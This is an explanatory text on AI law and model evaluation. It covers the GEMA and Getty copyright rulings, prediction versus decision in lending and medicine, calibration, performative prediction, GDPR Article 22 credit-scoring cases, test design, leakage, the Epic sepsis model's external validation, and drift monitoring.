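In the English case, Getty similarly alleged that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission. During the trial, Getty dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped the claim about infringing outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. That left a claim that Stability had imported and distributed an "infringing copy", namely the model.

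Getty argued that a model was an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have involved infringement, and training had involved copying its pictures onto servers. It did not allege that the weights contained any of the pictures. The judge accepted that a file with no physical form can be an infringing copy, but she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, and these weights never had. She contrasted them with a memory chip in an earlier case, which had been an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it held a copied game.

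| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs and other pictures |
| Did the claimant say that the model held copies? | Yes | No |
| Evidence of memorisation | Near-verbatim lyrics in the output | None for any of Getty's works |
| Legal question | Is a memorised text a reproduction? | Is a model an infringing copy because its training used copies? |
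| Answer | Yes | No, if it never contained a copy |

The contradiction is smaller than the results suggest. The High Court noted that the technical experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of training pictures, but it had no evidence that this had happened with Getty's. An expert also told the court that the model could not store all its training pictures, because the weights took up 3.44 gigabytes and one of the training data sets about 220 terabytes. That is right, but the difference in size doesn't rule out storing a few thousand. The English court has not yet decided whether numbers that reliably reproduce a picture "store" it, and a claimant who could extract a particular work from the weights would raise that question.

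The answer would still depend on the work and the model, so Cooper and colleagues think memorisation claims are badly suited to American class actions, in which one case decides the rights of many authors.

Neither judgment was final, so it is worth checking for appeal decisions before relying on either. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI* says that OpenAI announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, and calls it surprising that the judges did not refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that in December 2025 the English judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025).

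### Blocking an output

When a model has memorised a text, companies often respond by blocking it. Stability blocked certain prompts, and a chatbot provider can add a filter that stops known lyrics before the user sees them. These measures don't change the parameters. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filter, and a differently worded prompt may get past it. The EDPB likewise notes that measures on outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without affecting direct extraction from the model.

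The reply is that stored text harms nobody until the model outputs it. If the weights never leave the provider's servers and the filter works, users receive no lyrics or addresses. This position has some legal support in the United States. Cooper and colleagues think there is a strong fair use argument for a model that memorises works but produces only non-infringing outputs.

That reply is fair for a hosted product if someone has tested the filter against determined users. It fails for a model that people can download. The High Court found that UK users had downloaded versions of Stable Diffusion perhaps millions of times, and a block on Stability's own service can't reach those copies. The reply also fails where storage itself is unlawful. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop both storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany and reproducing them, so a filter alone would not satisfy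 the order.

If a vendor says that a product "does not reproduce training data", this may be true only because a filter blocks the output. Evidence about what training left in the weights comes only from testing the model with its filters off, using long prompts taken from the works or records in question.

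## From prediction to decision

A model only computes outputs, and a person or a rule has to turn them into action. Entry 3.1.27 of the ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a *prediction* as the primary output of an AI system when it receives input data or information. Recommendations, decisions and actions may follow as additional outputs. The standard treats prediction, decision and action under separate headings.

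A prediction in this sense doesn't have to be about the future. The notes to the entry list translating a text, creating a synthetic image and diagnosing a power failure that has already happened as examples. A chatbot's answer about interest rates is therefore a prediction, and so is the 0.289 that the invented lender's formula gives for the first applicant.

### The lender's cut-off

To choose a cut-off, the lender needs two numbers that don't come from training. Suppose it gains 100 if a borrower repays and loses 500 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected value of the loan is

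100 × (1 − p) − 500 × p = 100 − 600p

Refusing is worth 0, so lending pays only if p is below 100/600, or about 0.167. In general, the cut-off is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

The applicant with one missed payment has p = 0.289, so the expected value of that loan is −73. For the applicant with the same debts and no missed payment, p is 0.142 and the expected value is +15. Both will probably repay, so a model that reported only the most probable outcome would predict repayment for both. A lender who relied on that prediction would make both loans and, on average, lose money on the first.

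The cut-off depends on the stakes, even if the model stays the same. If the lender could recover enough of the debt to reduce its loss on a default to 200, the cut-off would rise to 0.333 and both applicants would get loans. A validator checking a product's cut-off should ask what gain and loss it assumes, and who chose them. The lender's calculation also leaves out the applicants' interests. Someone who needs a car to get to work loses a good deal if they are refused a loan, and a hospital or court that sets a cut-off has to put some value on such losses.

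### Calibration

A cut-off of 0.167 works only if the probabilities are right. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 14.2% of the applicants who score 0.142 should default. If 20% of them default, the lender will still grant these loans, because the score is below the cut-off, and will lose an average of 20 on each instead of gaining 15.

A test of ranking wouldn't reveal this error, because applicants with higher scores may still default more often than those with lower scores. Ranking is enough if the lender has money for exactly 500 loans and wants the 500 safest applicants, but it doesn't show whether the 500th loan is worth granting.

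If the error is the same for everyone on the log-odds scale, the lender can correct it by raising the formula's constant from −3 to about −2.59. This changes 0.142 to 0.2 and 0.289 to 0.38, and leaves the order of applicants unchanged. The lender would need recent loans to check that the same correction works for all applicants.

Calibration isn't enough for good decisions either. Suppose that half of 100 applicants have a 5% chance of default and the other half 25%. A model that gives everybody 15% is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. The lender would grant all 100 loans and expect to gain 1,000. If the model instead gave each applicant the correct 5% or 25%, the lender would grant only the 50 safer loans and expect to gain 3,500.

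Moving a model to a new place can ruin its calibration. Some American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tool was developed from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions, but that violent reoffending in some places that use it is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Thresholds that suit the original data are badly wrong there, so courts detain too many people.

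A cut-off also stops the lender from collecting the evidence it needs to check the model. If it refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 0.167, it never learns how many of them would have repaid. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had the same problem when comparing an algorithm with judges' bail decisions, because records of new crimes exist only for defendants whom judges released. To find out, the lender could grant loans to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If the model is right, 100 loans to applicants like the first would cost the lender about 7,300.

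### Patterns that past treatment left behind

A well-calibrated prediction can still mislead if it depends on how people were treated in the past. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma *lowered* the risk of death. As Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate.

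The pattern was real, and it would have held on test records from the same hospitals. It was accurate for asthmatic patients who were going to receive intensive care. A hospital that used it to send them home would have withdrawn the treatment that made it accurate. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models was a set of rules that people could read. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

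The lender could make the same mistake. Suppose its staff have always phoned heavily indebted borrowers every month, and few of these borrowers default. A model fitted to the records would rate them as safe, and a manager might conclude that the calls are unnecessary. A validator should therefore find out what the organisation did for the people in the records and whether it will continue.

### Predictions that change the outcome

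Putting the model into use may also change the conditions that the records describe. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt formalized this problem mathematically in 2020 as *performative prediction*, in which predictions influence what they predict. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), sociologists had already described a case in finance, where the Black–Scholes–Merton model of option prices "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

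Suppose the lender charges more interest to people with higher predicted risk, and the higher interest makes their loans harder to repay. For one group of borrowers, let the actual default rate be 0.10 plus half the predicted rate. If the model predicts 0.12, the actual rate is 0.16. The lender retrains the model on those loans, so it predicts 0.16, and the actual rate rises to 0.18. After another retraining, the model predicts 0.18 and the actual rate is 0.19. With further retraining, both rates approach 0.20, where they are equal.

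Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*. The lender's model is now calibrated and would pass an accuracy check every year. But half the defaults result from the extra interest the lender charges because of the prediction. If the lender priced these loans as risk-free, only 10% would default.

The best prediction as measured by *performative risk*, a common measure, is a false one. Performative risk is the average loss on the outcomes that follow from using a model. With squared error as the loss, always predicting 0.20 gives a performative risk of 0.16, while always predicting 0, which is wrong for the 10% who default, gives 0.10. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves the more extreme result that a predictor can satisfy a demanding form of calibration and still have the highest possible performative risk.

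*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects that this research treats performativity as a technical problem to solve. It calls for continuous institutional engagement instead of a search for equilibrium. The lender example supports the objection because it has an equilibrium that nobody should want. But the lender still needs the mathematics to find out how many defaults its prices cause.

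A lender can't easily learn from its ordinary records how much the interest rate it charges affects default. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention, with the prediction as one cause of the outcome. The lender computes each prediction from facts that also affect default, so if it always follows one pricing rule, the effect of the rate is mixed up with the effect of those facts. To separate them, it would have to charge some similar borrowers different rates.

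### A harmful model that passes its test

In medicine, a prediction can lead doctors to withhold treatment that would have proved it wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients who are more likely to survive, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit.

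To see what happens to the test results, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing ones. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Policy | Survivors among 100 with slow tumours | Survivors among 100 with fast tumours | AUC |
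|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat slow tumours only | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUC goes *up*, because tumour growth now separates survivors from the rest more clearly.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group does worse than under the old policy, and self-fulfilling if the AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that some models are both. Their proof covers a simple setting, in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose score is above a threshold. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, whose distribution doesn't change. If treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, the AUC can't fall, however good or bad the model was on the old data.

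In this setting, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on what the model predicts and on the earlier policy:

| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good, such as survival | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
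| Good, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row shows the most familiar case. If doctors give an effective drug to people the model identifies as being at high risk of a heart attack, many of them never have one, so the model looks less accurate because it helped prevent the heart attacks it predicted. A hospital would be wrong to withdraw it for poor accuracy. By contrast, in simulations that didn't assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment.

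Checking calibration would have revealed that something had changed in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. A second theorem generalises this. If a model is calibrated before deployment and stays calibrated afterwards without retraining, then either treatment hasn't changed or it has changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

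van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. That goes too far, because the theorem counts only the predicted outcome. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have been spared the side effects.

The second table shouldn't be used as a general rule either. The proofs don't cover continuous features or an earlier policy that already varied from person to person, and the lender has both. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best evidence would come from a trial that gives the model to a random subset of doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. A lender could do the same with its branches. Comparing results before and after deployment is cheaper, but interest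 rates or other policies may have changed in the meantime.

### When a decision needs the effect of an action

Some decisions depend on what an action would change, which a forecast doesn't show. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, but someone facing a drought and considering a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

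They express this in one equation, where π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. Evaluating it requires a prediction because it depends on the outcome Y. For example, an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains. The second term includes the effect of the action on the outcome, so evaluating it requires causal evidence. This term is zero for the umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. A rain dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain, so its first term is zero.

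Once the terms of a loan are fixed, granting or refusing it is close to an umbrella problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues include lenders' judgements of creditworthiness among their examples. Deciding which borrowers to phone is different because it depends on how much a call would reduce each borrower's risk. Suppose a call costs 10 and a default costs 500. If a call would reduce one borrower's risk from 0.40 to 0.39, it would save an expected 5. If it would reduce another's from 0.20 to 0.10, it would save an expected 50. A lender that phones only the riskier borrower therefore has an expected loss of 5 and misses an expected net gain of 40 from phoning the other.

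To choose well, the lender needs a model that predicts the outcome both with and without a call. Adding past calls as an input isn't enough, because its staff probably phoned the people they were most worried about. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational Data-Driven Optimization* studies the same problem in pricing, where sellers use predicted revenue to set prices even though they can't isolate the effect of price from their data. For example, if a hotel charges more in busy weeks, its records will show high prices alongside full rooms.

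### The dispute over predictive optimisation

Researchers disagree about how often real decisions resemble the umbrella example. Kleinberg and colleagues think that such decisions are common and that economists neglect them. Their main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so surgery does little good for a patient who dies within a year. They trained a model on 65,395 operations from 2010, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695 operations.

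Kleinberg and colleagues excluded deaths in the first month after surgery, which the operation itself might have caused, to keep the problem one of prediction. Of all patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the death rate was 43.5% according to the paper's table but 56% according to its text. The table is probably right, because its figure fits much better with the statement in the text that this group accounted for 10% of all such deaths.

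They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients with average risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. By the paper's count, it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived long enough to benefit, more than three quarters of those who lost their place. A 10% cut-off is hard to justify without deciding how much pain a wrongly postponed operation causes, which the model can't estimate.

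Wang and colleagues take the opposite side. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person automatically on the basis of the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages they compiled 47 examples, and examined eight that they thought particularly important. They found seven recurring flaws:

- an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision;
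- the model may predict a poor proxy;
- the people it meets may differ from those in the training data;
- some social outcomes are hard to predict by any method;
- performance may differ between groups;
- people may have no real way to contest a decision, and giving them one reduces the savings from automation;
- people may change their behaviour to suit the system.

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid these flaws. In their 2022 abstract, they called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", while in their 2024 journal abstract they wrote that it fails "on its own terms". The later wording is a stronger factual claim, that the systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

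The two sides disagree about bail. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as a prediction problem, since a judge has to estimate whether a defendant would commit a crime if released. Wang and colleagues point to research suggesting that a higher bail amount, set because of predicted reoffending, can itself make reoffending more likely. They can both be right, because the choice between release and detention depends mainly on a prediction, while the choice of bail amount also depends partly on how that amount affects the defendant's behavior.

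Lending also involves a prediction and a separate decision. One of the eight systems, from the American company Upstart, predicts repayment or future salary, and the company uses the result to decide whether to lend and at what rate. The rate affects how hard the loan is to repay, so a good forecast isn't enough to set it.

Some of the evidence against predictive optimisation is also ambiguous. As evidence of the limits of prediction, Wang and colleagues cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63 in hospital use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, who cite the same study, note that a low AUC after deployment can also mean that doctors acted on the warnings and prevented the outcome. The AUC alone is not enough to tell which happened.

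Defenders can also point to large estimated benefits. In a simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, described in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, an algorithm's bail decisions reduced every category of crime while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each would more than pay for itself. They conclude that these uses deserve much more development and careful evaluation, but not that governments should expand them.

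Wang and colleagues argue convincingly that developers should bear the burden of proof, but less convincingly that the systems are worse than what they replace. They chose the eight examples for their importance, so the flaws may be less common in other systems. A loan officer also relies on proxies and experience with past customers, and the officer's judgment may be harder to challenge than a formula. The lender should have to show that its model leads to better decisions than its officers made, and neither a high AUC nor a list of flaws is enough to settle that question.

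### When a credit score is itself a decision

The law doesn't always separate a prediction from a decision as clearly as ISO/IEC do. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case on credit scores is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

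A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The agency wouldn't owe the applicant an explanation because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

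On this reasoning, the legal status of a score depends on what its buyers do with it. If the invented lender sold its score of 0.289 to banks that refuse nearly everyone with such a score, the lender would be making a decision under Article 22, but it might not be if the banks gave the score little weight. The court took the facts about the banks' behaviour from the German court (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a company that sells scores should collect its own evidence of how often customers go against them. The lender's own refusals are a simpler case, because the GDPR's recitals give automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

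Credit scoring can still be legal after *SCHUFA*. Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. *SCHUFA* went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption applied, according to the law firm Michalsons. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in another credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result. A complex formula isn't enough, and a company that claims a trade secret must let the regulator or court weigh that claim against the person's rights.

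Article 22 may change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, one of which would let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would move away from the present general ban. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

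The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament start only once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a new text takes effect, a lender that automatically refuses applicants needs one of the three exceptions and must let them reach a person, give their side and contest the refusal.

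## Checking accuracy on new cases

Before a lender relies on a model, someone has to test it on cases that were not used to build it. They should decide before the test what the model is for and what result would be good enough, because a developer who sees the results first can nearly always find some measure on which the model does well.

The hypothetical lender wants help deciding which applicants, other than students, should get personal loans. The lender might reasonably require that the formula, with its cut-off of 0.167, earn more per 1,000 applicants than the loan officers did. Requiring 90% accuracy would be a poor choice because a useless model can reach it.

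### Verification and validation

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2), published in November 2025, is a technical specification that applies the existing software testing standards to AI. It defines *verification* as using objective evidence to confirm that a product meets its specified requirements, and *validation* as using such evidence to confirm that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

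An engineer can verify the lender's software by entering a debt share of 30% and one missed payment and checking that it returns 0.289. To validate the software, the lender must find out whether about 29% of such applicants default and whether using the software improves its decisions.

A product can pass verification and fail validation. For example, the credit bureau may count missed payments over two years when the formula requires a one-year count. If the specification is only "use the bureau's count", the software meets it, but its predictions are still wrong.

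The specification adds two stages, data testing and model testing, between testing the code and testing how the parts work together. A system with several models needs both stages for each model, so the lender's customer assistant, which contains a language model and a learned filter, needs two sets of tests. How much testing each part gets depends on how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure would do.

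ISO/IEC (2025) also define an "AI model" as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge" and explicitly include rules that experts supply. Under this definition, the loan officer's rule needs model testing too once it is in the software. Such testing is practical because anyone can compare the rule's predictions with past loans. The document lists a companion specification on verification and validation analysis, TS 42119-3, as "under publication", so a validator should check whether it has since come out.

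### Choosing the measure

Suppose 80 of the lender's 1,000 test loans ended in default. A model that predicts repayment for every borrower is right 920 times, for an accuracy of 92%, but it identifies none of the defaults. A second model flags 150 of the borrowers as likely to default, of whom 50 did. As before, the lender gains 100 on each repaid loan and loses 500 on each default.

| | Predicts repayment for everyone | Flags 150 borrowers |
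|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 920 | 870 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 87% |
| Defaults identified | 0 of 80 | 50 of 80 |
| Good borrowers refused | 0 | 100 |
| Lender's total gain | 52,000 | 67,000 |

The lender earns 15,000 more with the less accurate model. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but a default costs the lender five times as much as a lost customer.

Two other measures describe the second model better. Its *sensitivity*, the share of actual defaults that it flags, is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged borrowers who did default, is 50 out of 150, or 33%. A lower cut-off usually raises sensitivity and reduces positive predictive value, so a vendor who quotes only one of them gives an incomplete result. A lender that uses the probabilities themselves also has to check their calibration.

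Whatever the measure, a validator should compare the model's score with the score of the simplest possible rule on the same cases. Here, that comparison is enough to discredit the 92% figure.

### Stating the uncertainty

Test cases are a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Suppose a model is right on 450 of 500 cases, or 90%. The standard error, which measures how much such a score varies from sample to sample, is

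√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, from 87.4% to 92.6%. If we drew many samples of 500 cases and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases.

The formula doesn't work for a perfect score. If a model makes no mistakes in 500 cases, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the model could still make mistakes on other cases. A common approximation puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the number of cases, which is 0.6% here. At that limit, a model that handles 100,000 cases a year would make 600 mistakes.

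When two models take the same test, the cases that only one of them gets right matter most for comparing them. For example, a new model might score 92% and the old one 90% because the new model is right on 20 cases that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 10 that the old one got right. The difference is 2 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 4.1. The new model is probably better, but the interval just includes zero, so the test doesn't rule out that it is no better.

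All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. If the 500 loans belong to 100 borrowers with five loans each, the test holds much less information than it would with 500 separate borrowers. One remedy is the *bootstrap*. A computer draws borrowers at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score using all of their loans. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores serves as the interval. Drawing single loans instead would again treat each loan as independent.

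No interval of this kind allows for wrong labels, unsuitable cases or a contaminated test.

### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when information the model won't have when it is used gets into its training or test. Suppose a lender with a much larger model splits its records randomly by loan. Of the 1,000 test loans, 200 belong to people whose other loans are in the training data, and the model has in effect memorised how those people behave. If it is right on all 200 and on 85% of the rest, its score is 88%, with an interval from 86% to 90%. Its accuracy on new borrowers is 85%, which is outside the interval. Splitting the records by borrower would have prevented this.

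Leakage can also come from an input. The lender's records might include the number of calls from its debt collectors. That number predicts default very well because staff phone people who have stopped paying, but it is zero for every new applicant. The test score won't reveal the problem, except perhaps by being implausibly high, so somebody has to check when each input's value is recorded.

A random split of loan records can train a model on loans made in 2025 and test it on loans made in 2023. Training on the earlier loans and testing on the later ones is closer to real use, where the model has to predict outcomes for new loans. This usually gives a lower score, but a more reliable estimate of how well the model will do on those loans.

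Choosing inputs before splitting the data is a mistake that is harder to notice. If a developer tries thousands of possible inputs on all 10,000 loans and keeps the 20 that best match the outcomes, some will match by luck, including on the test loans, because those loans were used to choose them. The developer has to set the test loans aside before making any choice that depends on outcomes.

These mistakes also appear in published research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's survey *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) documented leakage in papers from many scientific fields.

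### Testing at another site: the Epic sepsis model

Even a clean test on held-back data covers only the place and period the data came from. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. To find out how much this difference affects accuracy, people test the model at another site, which medical researchers call external validation.

The best-known example is a model from Epic, a medical-records software company, that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).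 Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations.

*Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the sepsis model's AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two thirds of the sepsis patients and frequently raised false alarms. Epic disputed the findings.

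Some of the gap came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. So the two AUCs measure performance on different proxies for sepsis as well as in different hospitals.

The model's results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, where random scores would get 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and at those where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

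*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found a pooled AUC of 0.65, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.70. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. Because the interval describes the average AUC, a hospital outside those studies can't assume that its own AUC would fall within it.

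Epic released a new version in 2022, replacing a form of logistic regression with a model that combines many small decision trees. Each customer can tune the new model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons why the first version did poorly, including its use of antibiotics as an input, which resembles the collectors' calls. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a warning based on the order comes too late to be much use.

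The new version was tested on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, using the scores it produced in daily operation. For comparison, the alarm at each site was set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score at which the alarm catches 60% | Flagged encounters that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
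| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own AUC figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. But a hospital needs to know more than the AUC. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than Oregon's, because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. And if Michigan had used Emory's alarm setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

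Of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 involve sepsis, and the alarm catches 25 of them. It also goes off for 17% of the other 959, which is 163 false alarms. In total, it flags 188 encounters, 25 of which involve sepsis.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all cases.

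The measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one case. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, but the AUCs in the table treat a whole encounter as one case. If each score counts separately, as a prediction of sepsis in the next four hours, Michigan's AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.75. To find one case of sepsis that will occur in the next 12 hours, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site. A nurse who responds to alerts will care more about that number than about the AUC.

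A weakness of the 2026 study is that it counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction count as correct. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. But the old model was already triggering alarms at all four sites, so the earlier rates may have been distorted in the same way. The study was not designed to measure whether the model saves lives.

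According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. Before switching, a hospital can record the new version's scores without showing them to staff and compare the two versions on its own patients.

### Monitoring a model in use

A model can get worse after passing its tests, even if its parameters stay the same. ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard therefore lists continuous validation and re-evaluation among the stages of a system's life after deployment, and the testing specification says that periodically repeating the original model tests is essential.

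The specification defines *concept drift* as a change over time in the statistical properties of the input data that makes a model perform worse. Many researchers instead use the term for a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The lender has to watch for both, because a team that monitored only the inputs would miss the rise in recorded defaults if the branches stopped granting payment holidays.

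Changes in the inputs are the quicker of the two to detect, because nobody has to wait for loans to go wrong. Banks often use the *population stability index*. For each group of applicants, an analyst subtracts the old share from the new one, multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of new over old, and adds up the answers:

| Missed payments last year | Share in training data | Share this month | Contribution |
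|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| One | 18% | 22% | 0.008 |
| Two or more | 2% | 8% | 0.083 |

The total is about 0.10. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift, so this one is borderline. Most of the total comes from the smallest group, on which the lender's formula had hardly any data. An analyst who looked only at the total might decide to wait another month.

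Changes in the outcome take longer to appear. Suppose the formula predicts an average default rate of 8% for 1,000 new loans. The lender should expect about 80 defaults, and if the formula is still accurate, the number will fall between 63 and 97 about 95% of the time. If 105 borrowers default, something has probably changed. But the lender defines default as a payment 90 days late within two years, so it won't have the full count until two years after the last loan. In the meantime, it can compare early signs, such as missed first payments, with those of earlier borrowers at the same point in their loans.

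A monthly check with a 95% range also raises a false alarm about one month in 20. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The lender should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, perhaps by reviewing 200 loan files, or its staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

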